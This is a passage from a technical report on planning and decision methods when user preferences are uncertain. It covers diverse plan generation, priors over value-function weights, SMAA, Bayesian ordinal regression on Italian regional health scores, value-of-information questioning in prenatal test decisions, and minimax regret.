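2. Work out which cell of the grid it falls in.
3. Forbid that cell and search again.
4. Stop when no new cell is reachable or there are enough plans.

In a fleet of ten identical trucks, a one-truck plan has ten copies that differ only in which truck is used. A grid based on the number of trucks used and the order of deliveries would put all ten copies in the same cell, so the loop would keep only one of them.

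Abdelwahed and colleagues compared FBI with FI, a planner that forbids each plan it finds along with its reorderings. The features were plan length, resources used and the order in which plans achieve their goals. When asked for five plans of the shortest possible length, FBI covered 4.4 cells on average and FI covered 3.6 across the 183 tasks that both solved, even when FI picked its five plans from a larger pool to cover as many cells as possible. FBI solved 213 of the 1,450 tasks, while FI solved 559. When plans could be up to twice the shortest length, FBI solved 65 and FI solved 603. Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute FBI's low totals to the simple way they encoded the problems. As with the earlier distances, the planner that scored higher was built to maximise the measure used to evaluate it, and no users took part.

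*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to problems that are awkward to describe in a planning language, by replacing the description with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In the runs that asked for ten plans, the planner covered 537 cells on the 73 problems that it and a simpler version both solved. The simpler version, which ruled out only exact repeats, covered 195. But the full planner took about eight minutes per problem instead of 24 seconds, and solved 78 problems in total against 179. It also needs a separate true-or-false variable for each possible cost, which makes it hard to ask for plans that cost less than a given amount.

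### From a grid to a distribution over weights

Once the modeller has named the features, a value function is possible again, but it requires more information than the grid contains. The cells show only that plans differ on a feature, and a value function also depends on which value of that feature the user would prefer and how much she cares about it.

For some features the better direction is obvious. In Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, one of three case studies concerns land use in the Scottish town of St Andrews. The features are a sustainability score and a diversity score, both from 0 to 100, and planners want both to be high. If these are the only features that matter and the linear form fits, we can write

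V(p, w) = w × sustainability(p) + (1 − w) × diversity(p)

where higher is better, and put a prior on w. The planner found one layout with high sustainability and moderately high diversity, and another with high sustainability and below-average diversity. Unless the second layout has a higher exact sustainability score within its category, no value of w gives anyone a reason to choose it. Covering cells and offering good choices are different aims, and the second requires at least the direction of each feature.

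Other features have no natural direction. Collecting the image first is neither better nor worse than collecting the soil first until the user says so. The modeller can still turn such a feature into a number. Suppose a scientist wants the image first but can't say how much that is worth. Let late(p) be 1 if the image does not come first and 0 if it does, and let

V(p, w) = length(p) + w × late(p)

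where length is the number of actions and lower is better. A plan of 14 actions that takes the image first scores 14, and a plan of 10 actions that takes it later scores 10 + w. The longer plan is better when w is above 4. If the scientist cared about the full order of the three tasks, the function would need up to five such weights, one for each order other than a baseline.

The modeller still has to design these features, which Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge takes work. In their case studies, they acted as the domain expert themselves. They suggest that a future system could learn features from data or refine them with user feedback.

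Some users want a whole set of scenarios, so they don't need a distribution over weights to help them choose one. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, generate such sets for analysts who need to prepare for several possible futures. In one case study, the features are whether each of 15 pairs of countries is at war, which allows 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program found eight reachable outcomes. Between them, these included all three wars that broke out among the countries over the next five years. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't rank the scenarios by cost or likelihood, because the analyst wants to see the unfamiliar ones too.

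The rover scientist has to choose one plan, so the distribution matters for her. If w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the longer plan is better with probability 0.6. If the range extends to 20, the probability is 0.8. Both figures depend on the assumption that every value in the interval is equally likely.

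## What a uniform prior over weights assumes

In the rover example, doubling the range of the weight made the longer plan more likely to be the better one, although nobody had learnt anything new about the scientist. A uniform prior must be defined over some region, and the choice of region affects the results. A uniform prior is still the usual starting point. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, note that many works use one when no information about preferences is available, and Nguyen and colleagues also use one in this case in their temporal planner.

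The oldest argument for a uniform prior is the principle of indifference, which says that two values should get the same probability if there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. A planner that knows nothing about w has no reason to favour 0.2 over 0.7. Information theory leads to the same answer. The entropy of a density h, −∫ h(w) ln h(w) dw, measures how spread out the density is, and the uniform density has the highest entropy of all densities on the interval from 0 to 1. On this argument, any other density would add information the planner does not have. Uniform priors are also convenient because, after error-free answers, probabilities are ratios of lengths, areas or volumes.

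The arguments from indifference and maximum entropy share a weakness because both start from w, which is only one way to describe a user. The exchange rate between time and cost, r = w/(1 − w), describes the same preferences. A planner with no information about w has none about r either, but a density that is flat in w is not flat in r. If w is uniform, the probability that r is below x is x/(1 + x), so half the probability lies between 0 and 1, a sixth between 1 and 2, and a twelfth between 2 and 3. Entropy also depends on the choice of variable, so the density with the highest entropy for w is not the one with the highest entropy for r.

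### Changing the units

The seven plans from the temporal planning example show how much this can matter. Plan p7 suits users who would pay less than 2 of the original cost units to save one unit of time, p1 suits those who would pay more than 10/3, and p3 suits those in between. The table gives the probability of each group under four priors. The percentages are this report's calculations from the plans' times and costs.

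| Prior | p7 | p3 | p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w uniform, original units | 67 | 10 | 23 |
| w uniform, cost in units ten times smaller | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| w uniform, both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 44 | 13 | 43 |
| r uniform from 0 to 10, original units | 20 | 13 | 67 |

The user is the same in every row. A uniform w always puts half of the probability below an exchange rate of one unit of cost per unit of time. If the cost units become ten times smaller, this halfway point drops to a tenth of an original unit, so the prior shifts toward users who are much less willing to pay for speed. When both features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the halfway point is where the full range of times (8) is worth as much as the full range of costs (20), which is 2.5 original units of cost per unit of time. Choosing the units therefore sets the halfway point, m, which determines p7's share, 2/(2 +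 m), and p1's share, m/(m + 10/3).

Rescaling the features can change what the planner does. If it could show only one of the seven plans, it would show p7 in the original units but p3 with both features rescaled. In the two-flight example, the planner booked flight B, but it would have booked flight A if it had measured cost in thousands of dollars instead of hundreds.

Rescaling doesn't change whether one set of plans dominates another. Multiplying every cost by ten doesn't change which plan is cheaper, so p3 still dominates p4 and p5 still dominates p6. So at any w, the best score in {p3, p5} is still better than the best in {p4, p6}, and averaging over any density preserves that order. The lower convex hull also stays the same, because p7, p3 and p1 are each still best for some exchange rate.

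The shares change because each share is the probability that w lies between two points, which correspond to two exchange rates. Changing the units moves those points, while the density over w stays flat. It can also change which of two sets has the lower ICP, if neither set dominates the other. In the original units, {p2, p5} had a slightly lower (better) ICP than {p1, p3}. With both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, {p1, p3} has the lower ICP, at 0.36 against 0.43.

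### Adding features

With n weights that sum to one, a uniform prior gives each weight a mean of 1/n, and the probability that a particular weight exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. With two features, each weight exceeds one half with probability 1/2. With six features, each has a mean of 1/6 and exceeds one half with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Two weights can't both exceed one half, so the probability that any of the six does is 6/32, or about 19 per cent. The prior therefore assigns a probability of about 81 per cent to the user not caring about any one feature more than all the others combined, which is a strong assumption about a traveller who may just want the cheapest ticket.

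The number of features is partly up to the modeller. Suppose a travel planner with two features, time and cost, splits cost into fares and baggage fees. Under a uniform prior over the weights, the mean weight on time falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that time has more than half the total weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

A programmer can also change the prior by accident, by drawing six numbers separately from the interval between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their total. This method produces a large weight only when the other five draws are all small, so the probability that a given weight exceeds one half is 1/720, compared with 1/32 under the uniform prior.

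### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

Instead of choosing one set of weights, an analyst can report how much of the weight space favours each option. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, does this with two main indices. In the notation of Arcidiacono and colleagues, where higher values are better, the rank acceptability index of option a for rank r is

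bʳ(a) = ∫ f(w) dw, over the weights for which a has rank r

and the pairwise winning index of a over b is

p(a, b) = ∫ f(w) dw, over the weights for which a scores better than b

Here f is the density over the weights. In practice a program draws a large sample of weight vectors and counts how often each result occurs. The percentages for the seven plans above are rank acceptability indices for first place.

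The original method used only first-place rankings. Its successor, SMAA-2, uses every rank, which helps to identify good compromises, as *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis to measure the value* explains. Plan p5, for example, is never the best of the seven, but with the original units and a uniform w, it comes second half the time.

SMAA can also describe the kind of person who would choose a given option. An option's central weight vector is the average of the weights for which that option is best. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) interprets it as the preferences of a typical decision maker who would put that option first. In the original units, the typical user who would put p7 first has a w of 1/3, and the typical user who would put p1 first has a w of about 0.88. A committee that can't agree on weights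 may find it easier to say which of these users it resembles. The confidence factor is the probability that an option comes first at its own central weights, which is useful when the features themselves are uncertain.

An index of 67 per cent for p7 doesn't mean that 67 per cent of real users would choose it, unless real users' weights are distributed according to f. The index also doesn't measure how much better p7 is, whereas the ICP averages the actual scores.

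Arcidiacono and colleagues object to giving equal probability to every value function that fits a person's answers. They work out a reference value function from the person's comparisons and give each sampled function a probability that decreases with its distance from the reference. They choose these probabilities to make the person's stated preferences as probable as possible. Their approach can distinguish firm statements from tentative ones, such as a tendency to prefer a to b. However, the distance between two weight vectors depends on the units of the features, so this method needs a sensible scale too.

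### Better-informed priors

If the planner rescales each feature over a stated range, the feature's weight measures how much the user values going from the worst end of that range to the best. The range then matters as much as the units did. Suppose the planner finds an eighth plan with time 20 and cost 25. Nobody would choose it, since p1 costs the same and is much faster. But if the planner rescales over all the plans it has found, the range of times doubles and the shares of p7, p3 and p1 change from 44, 13 and 43 per cent to 62, 11 and 27. It is safer to fix the ranges before the search, based on the times and costs that the user considers realistic.

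Once the ranges are fixed, the planner can ask the user to rank the objectives by importance. For the original seven plans, it could ask whether the user would rather cut the time from 12 to 4 or the cost from 25 to 5. If the user chooses time, the rescaled w is above 1/2, so p7 can't be the best plan, and a uniform prior over the remaining values gives p1 a share of 86 per cent. If the user chooses cost, p1 can't be the best plan, and p7's share is 89 per cent.

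With six features, knowing the complete order of the weights leaves 1/720 of the weight space and raises the mean weight of the top feature from 0.17 to 0.41. But the probability that the top feature has more than half the total weight is still only 19 per cent, because the order doesn't specify how large the largest weight is.

IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* applies this approach to rimonabant, a weight-loss drug. The analysts considered three cases, in which they knew nothing about the weights on its benefits and risks, a range for each weight, or only the order of importance. When they knew only the ranges, they still assumed a uniform distribution within them.

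A Dirichlet distribution lets the modeller combine a best guess with a degree of confidence. For weights that sum to one, its density is proportional to

w₁^(α₁ − 1) × w₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × wₙ^(αₙ − 1)

The mean of each weight is its α divided by the sum of all the α's. A larger sum makes the distribution more precise, concentrating it around the means. If every α is 1, the density is uniform.

Saint-Hilary, Cadour and colleagues (2017), in *A simple way to unify multicriteria decision analysis*, proposed this distribution for weighing the benefits of medicines against their risks. They interpret the precision as how confident the decision makers are in their stated weights. Saint-Hilary (2018) describes the model as covering everything from exact weights to no information at all. In the rescaled version of the seven plans, a best guess of 0.7 for w with α's of 7 and 3 gives p1 a share of 82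 per cent, compared with 43 per cent under the uniform prior.

The modeller can also use the α's to counteract the effect of adding features. With six features, setting every α to 1/2 raises the probability that one feature has more than half the total weight from 19 to 45 per cent. But someone has to choose the α's. A Dirichlet distribution also can't represent a population in which people who care more about speed tend to care more about punctuality, because the higher one weight is, the lower the others always are on average.

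Data from other people can supply the α's. *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* fits a Dirichlet distribution to the answers of patients who first rank the features and then answer questions that narrow down each trade-off. In its simulations, one such question per trade-off was enough for reasonable estimates.

An analyst can test any prior by changing it and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A comparison of rimonabant with a placebo in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* failed this kind of test, because small adjustments to the weights changed which treatment was preferable. The weights came from a basic survey of team members. In such a case, learning more about the weights helps more than calculating more carefully with the existing ones.

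### Ranking Italian regions by health care

The prior should matter less as answers accumulate. A worked example by Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, makes it possible to see how quickly this happens. An imagined decision maker wants to rank the health systems of 21 Italian regions and autonomous provinces, using the Italian health ministry's 2024 scores for prevention, primary care and hospital care. All three features run from 0 to 100, the value function is their weighted sum, and higher is better. These are the scores of the four areas that usually come out on top:

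| Region | Prevention | Primary care | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veneto | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Tuscany | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Emilia Romagna | 97 | 89 | 92 |
| Trento | 98 | 83 | 97 |

Each weight starts with an independent Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which is exponential with mean 1. Dividing three such weights by their total gives the uniform prior over weights that sum to one. Grillo and Zappalà prove a limit on how much worse their method can predict a person's answers than the best fixed set of parameters chosen in hindsight. They justify the prior by the fact that it makes this limit as tight as their theory allows, not by indifference. The limit holds for any sequence of answers, but it concerns the method's predictions and is not evidence that people's weights are uniformly distributed.

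In each of three sessions, the decision maker puts a few regions in order and places up to 30 blank cards between neighbours. More cards mean a bigger difference. If z is the higher region's value minus the lower region's, the probability that the person states this order and uses e cards is

σ(z − θₑ) − σ(z − θₑ₊₁), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

The thresholds θ set how large a difference must be for one more card. They start at zero and increase, and the last is infinite. The method learns them along with the weights because people may use the cards differently. If no cards are allowed, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The posterior from each session becomes the prior for the next.

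The table shows the probabilities in per cent. The prior column was calculated for this report from the published scores, and the other columns are Grillo and Zappalà's results.

| Result | Prior | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veneto ranks first | 65.7 | 67.7 | 79.3 | 88.5 |
| Tuscany ranks first | 19.1 | 16.8 | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| Trento ranks first | 15.2 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
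| Emilia Romagna ranks above Trento | 46.8 | 47.6 | 52.3 | 56.5 |

The first session hardly changed the distribution of the weights. Before it, each weight had a 90 per cent probability of lying between 0.03 and 0.78. Afterwards, the intervals were 0.03 to 0.81 for prevention, 0.03 to 0.78 for primary care and 0.02 to 0.76 for hospital care. Veneto's 67.7 per cent therefore comes almost entirely from its scores and the uniform prior. An analyst who saw only that figure might easily think the decision maker's answers had established it.

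The later sessions had more effect: between the first session and the third, the median weight on prevention rose from 0.32 to 0.56 and the median on hospital care fell from 0.27 to 0.12. This helps Veneto, which leads Tuscany by three points on prevention and trails it by two on hospital care. The weights remained very uncertain, with a final interval of 0.11 to 0.88 for prevention. Veneto's first place doesn't require precise weights, because only Tuscany and Trento can overtake it. Tuscany does so only if hospital care has more than a third of the total weight, and Trento only if hospital care has more than four times the weight of primary care.

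The order of Emilia Romagna and Trento is much less certain. Emilia Romagna scores six points higher than Trento on primary care, five lower on hospital care and one lower on prevention, so small changes in the weights can reverse their order. Grillo and Zappalà's best estimate puts Emilia Romagna third and Trento fourth after every session, but the posterior probability of that order never rises above 56.5 per cent. The order also depends on the choice of scale. The features run from 0 to 100, but the actual scores run from 49 to 98 for prevention, 35 to 96 for primary care and 53 to 97 for hospital care. If we rescale the features to these narrower ranges, the probability that Emilia Romagna is ahead under a uniform prior falls from 47 to 38 per cent.

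Grillo and Zappalà also tested their method on simulated decision makers. After one session, it ranked the truly best option first 33 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent for a version of SMAA that samples uniformly from the value functions consistent with the answers. But they drew the decision makers' weights from a uniform distribution, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for a population in which most people care mainly about one feature.

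They then repeated the regional example with a more flexible value function, in which each feature's contribution is made up of three straight segments, each with its own weight. After three sessions Veneto still ranked first with probability 83 per cent, but Trento was now ahead of Emilia Romagna with probability 63.6 per cent. The form of the function can therefore change the order of two closely ranked options even when the answers are the same.

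Grillo and Zappalà add that this version identifies the importance of each feature considerably better, with a final interval of 0.29 to 0.63 for prevention. Part of the improvement comes from the prior. The weight on prevention is now the sum of three of the nine segment weights, and sums vary less than their parts, so its 90 per cent interval was already 0.11 to 0.60 before the first answer. The answers contain no information about some of the nine weights. Every region scores at least 35 on every feature, so each feature's segment from 0 to 33 adds the same amount to every region's value and cancels out of every comparison.

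## Prenatal testing and the value of a question

In the Italian example, no answer to a question about the lowest segments could change the ranking. A planner that can ask only a few questions should pick ones whose answers could change its recommendation. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied this idea to pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. Their program starts from a distribution they estimated from other women's preferences, rather than from a uniform prior.

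### The decision

The model includes two tests, chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and amniocentesis, both of which increase the risk of miscarriage. The risk is higher with CVS, but in the model it is more accurate and a woman can have it earlier. She chooses one test or neither, and after any result she decides whether to end the pregnancy. A strategy is a full set of these choices, and it takes the place of a plan here.

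Five features describe an outcome: the type of test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether and how the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she can have another pregnancy. They combine into 108 outcomes. Removing the impossible and very unlikely ones leaves more than 70.

Doctors often gave everyone the same advice, such as testing for all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best strategy depends considerably on how a woman feels about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Harris, Washington and colleagues concluded that patients' preferences affect the best course of action much more than the probabilities of the outcomes do.

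One weight per feature would be too simple for this decision. After a miscarriage, most women would presumably like to be able to conceive again, but the same may not be true after a healthy birth. The model therefore gives every outcome o its own utility u(o), and scores a strategy s by its expected utility:

EU(s, u) = Σ P(o | s) u(o), where higher is better

This is still a linear value function. The probabilities P(o | s) are the features of the strategy, and the utilities are the unknown weights.

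Interviewers usually measure a utility with a standard gamble. The woman chooses between outcome o for certain and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst with probability 1 − s. The interviewer varies s until the woman is indifferent, and that value of s is u(o). Chajewska and Koller (2000) report in a companion paper, *Utilities as Random Variables*, that interviewers can cover about ten outcomes an hour, so 70 outcomes would take about seven hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

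The program of Chajewska and colleagues asks for a single choice at one value of s, which shows whether u(o) is above or below s. It then often moves on to a different outcome instead of searching for the point of indifference. It assumes that every answer is free of error.

### What a question is worth

The value of information of a question is the expected improvement in the decision once the answer is known. If lower scores are better, as with the seven plans from the temporal planning example, the value of question q is

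VOI(q) = min_p E[V(p, w)] − Σₐ P(a) min_p E[V(p, w) | a]

The first term is the expected score of the best plan if the planner doesn't ask the question. The second is the expected score of the best plan after the planner hears answer a, averaged over the possible answers. For expected utility, where higher is better, each minimum becomes a maximum and the two terms swap.

With w uniform, the best single plan was p7, with an expected score of 8.5 (lower is better). A planner that knows w exactly has an expected score of 7.32, which is the hull's ICP. No series of questions can therefore improve the expected score by more than 1.18.

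Suppose the planner asks, "Do you prefer p7 or p1?" The two plans score the same at w = 5/7. A user who answers p7 has a w between 0 and 5/7, and p7's expected score over that range is 7.5. A user who answers p1 has a w between 5/7 and 1, where p1's expected score is 7. The expected score after the question is therefore the same as for showing both plans:

5/7 × 7.5 + 2/7 × 7 ≈ 7.36

The question is worth 1.14, or about 97 per cent of the maximum. The table compares it with some alternatives.

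| Question | Splits w at | Expected score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.50 | 0 |
| Does a unit of time matter more than a unit of cost? | 1/2 | 7.88 | 0.63 |
| p7 or p3? | 2/3 | 7.39 | 1.11 |
| p7 or p1? | 5/7 | 7.36 | 1.14 |
| p3 or p1? | 10/13 | 7.40 | 1.10 |
| Perfect knowledge of w | – | 7.32 | 1.18 |

The question about units of time and cost divides the users in half, so no other yes-or-no question reduces the uncertainty about w more. But it is worth only about half as much as the best question. If the user says that time matters more, w could still be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, and the planner has to compromise on p3. A question that splits the range below w = 1/3 is worth nothing, because p7 remains the best single plan after either answer.

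Occasional mistakes in users' answers reduce the question's value only slightly in this example. If users answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the value of "p7 or p1?" falls from 1.14 to 1.08, since most mistakes come from users for whom the two plans are almost equally good.

### Choosing questions and stopping

The medical program repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution.
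2. Estimate the expected regret of recommending it. If this is below a set tolerance, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to step 1.

The program estimates the regret in step 2 by drawing many utility functions from the current distribution, finding the best strategy for each, and averaging how far the current recommendation falls short of it.

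In step 3, s can take any value between 0 and 1 for every outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable s for an outcome is always one at which two strategies have the same expected utility. With the seven plans, for example, moving the split away from 5/7 would put some users on the wrong side, giving them p7 when p1 suited them better, or the reverse. The number of strategies to check for each outcome is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, so the calculation remains manageable.

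The number of questions depends on the user's answers. In the seven-plan example, the expected regret starts at 1.18 and falls to 0.02 if the user picks p7, or to 0.07 if she picks p1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the planner would stop if she picked p7 but ask another question if she picked p1.

### A prior from earlier patients

The data came from a study at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. At a counselling session, the researchers recruited women who had not yet decided which test to have, or in some cases whether to have one. Of the 70 women in the study, 51 completed the interview, which covered 22 outcomes.

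Chajewska and Koller model such a population as a mixture of groups, each with its own Gaussian distribution over utilities. The data don't show who belongs to which group, so the program alternates between estimating each woman's probable group and re-estimating each group's distribution. They tried models with one, two and three groups, and those with three fitted best. The groups differed in their average utilities and in how the features interact, although the sample was too small to establish the true structure.

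In the published tests of the question-asking program, Chajewska and colleagues used a simpler prior, a single Gaussian with independent utilities, because they thought 51 women were too few to estimate a complex distribution reliably. Under this prior, a woman's answer about miscarriage after CVS doesn't change the program's estimate of how she feels about miscarriage after amniocentesis, though the two utilities are very likely related. With data from more women, the program might have been able to use such relationships to ask even fewer questions.

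They estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women, tested the program on the rest, and repeated this until every woman had been in the test group. Each range below covers the results for mothers of different ages.

| Tolerance | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

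These are small numbers of questions for a problem with 108 outcomes. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier method that sorts past patients into clusters and uses a short series of questions to match each new patient to one. The later program needed far fewer questions than this method, and its regret was similar with the looser tolerance and much lower with the tighter one. Its questions were also fairly easy, since s was on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference.

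The worst cases are less reassuring. The 1998 scale runs from 0 for the woman's death to 1 for a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy, so a regret of 0.28 is as bad as a 28 per cent chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. The tolerance limits the average regret over the women the program might be advising, but not the regret of any one of them.

The tests also used utilities the women had already given, and no patient answered the adaptive questions. A real patient might be less consistent, and the program cannot recover from a wrong answer.

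Chajewska and colleagues did not run the program with a uniform prior, so their results don't show how many questions the learned prior saved. The closest evidence comes from Chajewska and Koller, who tested their method on artificial users. They estimated each user's weights once from her stated utilities alone and once with a penalty for distance from the population average, and the estimates with the penalty had lower error. However, they drew the users from the kind of distribution that their method assumes, which favours the learned prior. They also measured the accuracy of the weights rather than the quality of decisions.

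### Looking more than one question ahead

The program calculates the value of each question as if it were the last. This can go wrong when no single answer is enough to change the recommendation, and *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example.

Suppose six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, each with a utility of about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, each with a utility of about 0.05. All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be her favourites. Each pair has a risky option that gives either outcome with equal probability. The user can also choose a safe option with a utility of about 0.75.

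If the system asks no questions, each risky option has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe option is best. Suppose the system asks whether she likes a particular outcome. If she does, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky option has an expected utility of 0.725, still slightly worse than the safe one. If she doesn't, four pairs remain possible, and the best risky option has an expected utility of only 0.5. Since the recommendation is the same either way, the question has no value by itself.

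Two or three questions together would identify her favourite pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, a gain of 0.20. With error-free answers, this takes 2.67 questions on average. Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question would reduce the gain by about 0.05.

Under the stopping rule that Chajewska and colleagues state, their method would keep asking questions here, because the expected regret is about 0.20. But every question would have a value of zero, so the program would have no basis for picking a useful one. Boutilier says the method would ask nothing and recommend the safe option, which would be true of a program that asks a question only when its value exceeds the burden of asking it.

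His solution is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function, which doesn't change. At each step the system either asks a question, which has a cost c(q), or makes a recommendation, which ends the interview. If P is the current distribution over utility functions and Pᵣ is the distribution after response r, the value of the best policy is

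V*(P) = the larger of max_d EU(d, P) and max_q { −c(q) + γ Σᵣ P(r | q) V*(Pᵣ) }

The first term is the value of making the best recommendation d now. The second is the value of asking the best question and continuing optimally, with later rewards discounted by γ. The system needs no separate tolerance because it stops when no question is worth asking. The formula can also include the probability of a wrong answer, which Boutilier sets at 3 per cent in his examples.

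V* is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible distributions and questions. Boutilier approximates it in advance. With only four outcomes, the main part of this calculation took over three hours, but choosing a question afterwards took a few hundredths of a second. He calls the results preliminary and reports that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too loose. Looking one question ahead is much simpler, and in the seven-plan example it leaves only 3 per cent of the possible gain for later questions.

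### Costs and information in recent systems

A system can account for the user's effort without planning the whole interview. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for optimisation with several objectives, picks the action with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost, whether that action is a question to the user or an evaluation of another candidate solution. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts a question's expected information for the probability that people will answer it. A similar adjustment can change which question is best for the seven plans. If only half the users would compare p7 with p1, that question is worth 0.57 on average, while the simpler question about time and cost is worth 0.63 if everyone answers it.

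Both methods score questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's preferences. *GUIDE* (2026) uses the same measure to choose between different types of question, such as comparisons and free-text questions. Information gain is sensible if the system will later make many different decisions for the same person, but for a single decision it can favour the wrong question, as it does with the seven plans. *VISTA* (2026), which adapts a language model to a user after a few survey questions, is closer to the decision-based approach because it chooses the questions most informative about the particular answers it needs to predict.

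Many systems choose questions less carefully than this. Of the interactive optimisation methods reviewed in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), only two use the model's uncertainty to select questions. The others choose at random, show varied solutions, or keep asking about the current best solution.

### When the population is a poor guide

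A learned prior reduces the number of questions by treating some preferences as unlikely, so a patient who holds those preferences can get a worse plan. Suppose that, in the seven-plan example, 98 per cent of earlier patients had a w spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the other 2 per cent had a w between 0.9 and 1. Plan p7 is best for everyone in the first group and p1 for everyone in the second. Recommending p7 without asking anything has an expected regret of only 0.13, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.2 would do that. A new patient with w = 0.95 would then get a plan that scores 11.65, when p1 would have scored 5.05. Starting from a uniform prior, the planner would have asked at least one question and found p1 for her.

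The prior in this example is perfectly accurate about the population, so more data would not help her. An inaccurate prior would be worse. The San Francisco women had all come for counselling about prenatal tests, and a database of such women may contain few who would never consider one. The 1998 paper explicitly assumes that new users come from the same distribution as the people in the database. In the simulations of *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026), stopping at a set tolerance avoided many judgments when the underlying model was reasonably well calibrated, but that calibration is hard to verify for someone unlike the earlier users.

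The estimate of a patient's utility can be wrong even if she answers every question. Under a Gaussian prior, it is a weighted average of her answer and the population mean. If the mean is 0.8, she says 0.4, and the variance between people equals the variance of the errors in their answers, the estimate is 0.6. This improves on her answer if she was tired and careless, but it is a mistake if she meant 0.4. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the model to identify people with unusual answers and asking them more questions.

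That check works only if the interview has begun. The stopping rule in *VISTA* helps here because it ends the interview when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of the best score for that user at the start. The best first question scores 100 per cent of that value, so a planner that applied the rule to the value of information would ask every user at least one useful question, if one existed. For the two groups above, that question could be "p7 or p1?" An answer of p1 would show that the user belonged to the 2 per cent.

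## Minimising regret when no prior is assumed

The patient with w = 0.95 would have got a poor plan because the prior gave people like her a probability of only 2 per cent. A planner can also work without a prior. It keeps the set W of all weights that fit what the user has said, without treating any of them as more likely than the others, and chooses the plan whose largest regret over that set is smallest. If lower values are better, the size of that regret is

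MMR(W) = min_p max_w max_q [V(p, w) − V(q, w)], with w in W

For given weights w, the maximum over q finds the best plan, so the bracket becomes the regret of p. The maximum over w finds the user for whom p has the most regret, and the minimum over p selects the plan for which this worst-case regret is smallest. This rule is called minimax regret.

A simpler rule, maximin, picks the plan with the best worst-case value and ignores what other plans could have achieved. The name comes from problems with rewards, where the planner maximises the minimum value. In problems with costs, the planner minimises the highest score.

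### Three rules on the seven plans

The seven plans from the temporal planning example show how much these rules can differ. In the table, w can take any value from 0 to 1, and lower is better in every column.

| Plan | Expected score, uniform prior | Worst score | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 14.5 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| p2 | 14 | 22 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
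| p3 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| p4 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| p5 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| p6 | 12.5 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| p7 | 8.5 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The expected-value rule picks p7, and minimax regret picks p5. Maximin can't choose between them, because both have a worst score of 12.

Minimax regret recommends plan p5, even though p5 isn't the best plan for any w. With a linear value function, a plan's regret is always largest at one end of the interval, so it is enough to check a user who cares only about cost and a user who cares only about time. p5 costs 7 units more than the cheapest plan and takes 6 units longer than the fastest, so its maximum regret is 7. p7 is the cheapest plan but takes 8 units longer than the fastest, and every other plan also has a maximum regret of at least 8.

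The choice of p5 also depends on the planner having to commit to one plan. If it can choose at random, it can pick p7 with probability 7/15 and p3 with probability 8/15. This gives an average time of 9.3 and an average cost of 10.3, both better than p5's, and lowers the worst expected regret to 5.3. These averages may matter little to a user who makes the trip only once.

The planner prefers p5 to p7 because of very few users. The regret of p7 exceeds 7 only when w is above 27/28 (about 0.964). If the planner could rule out those values, it would pick p7.

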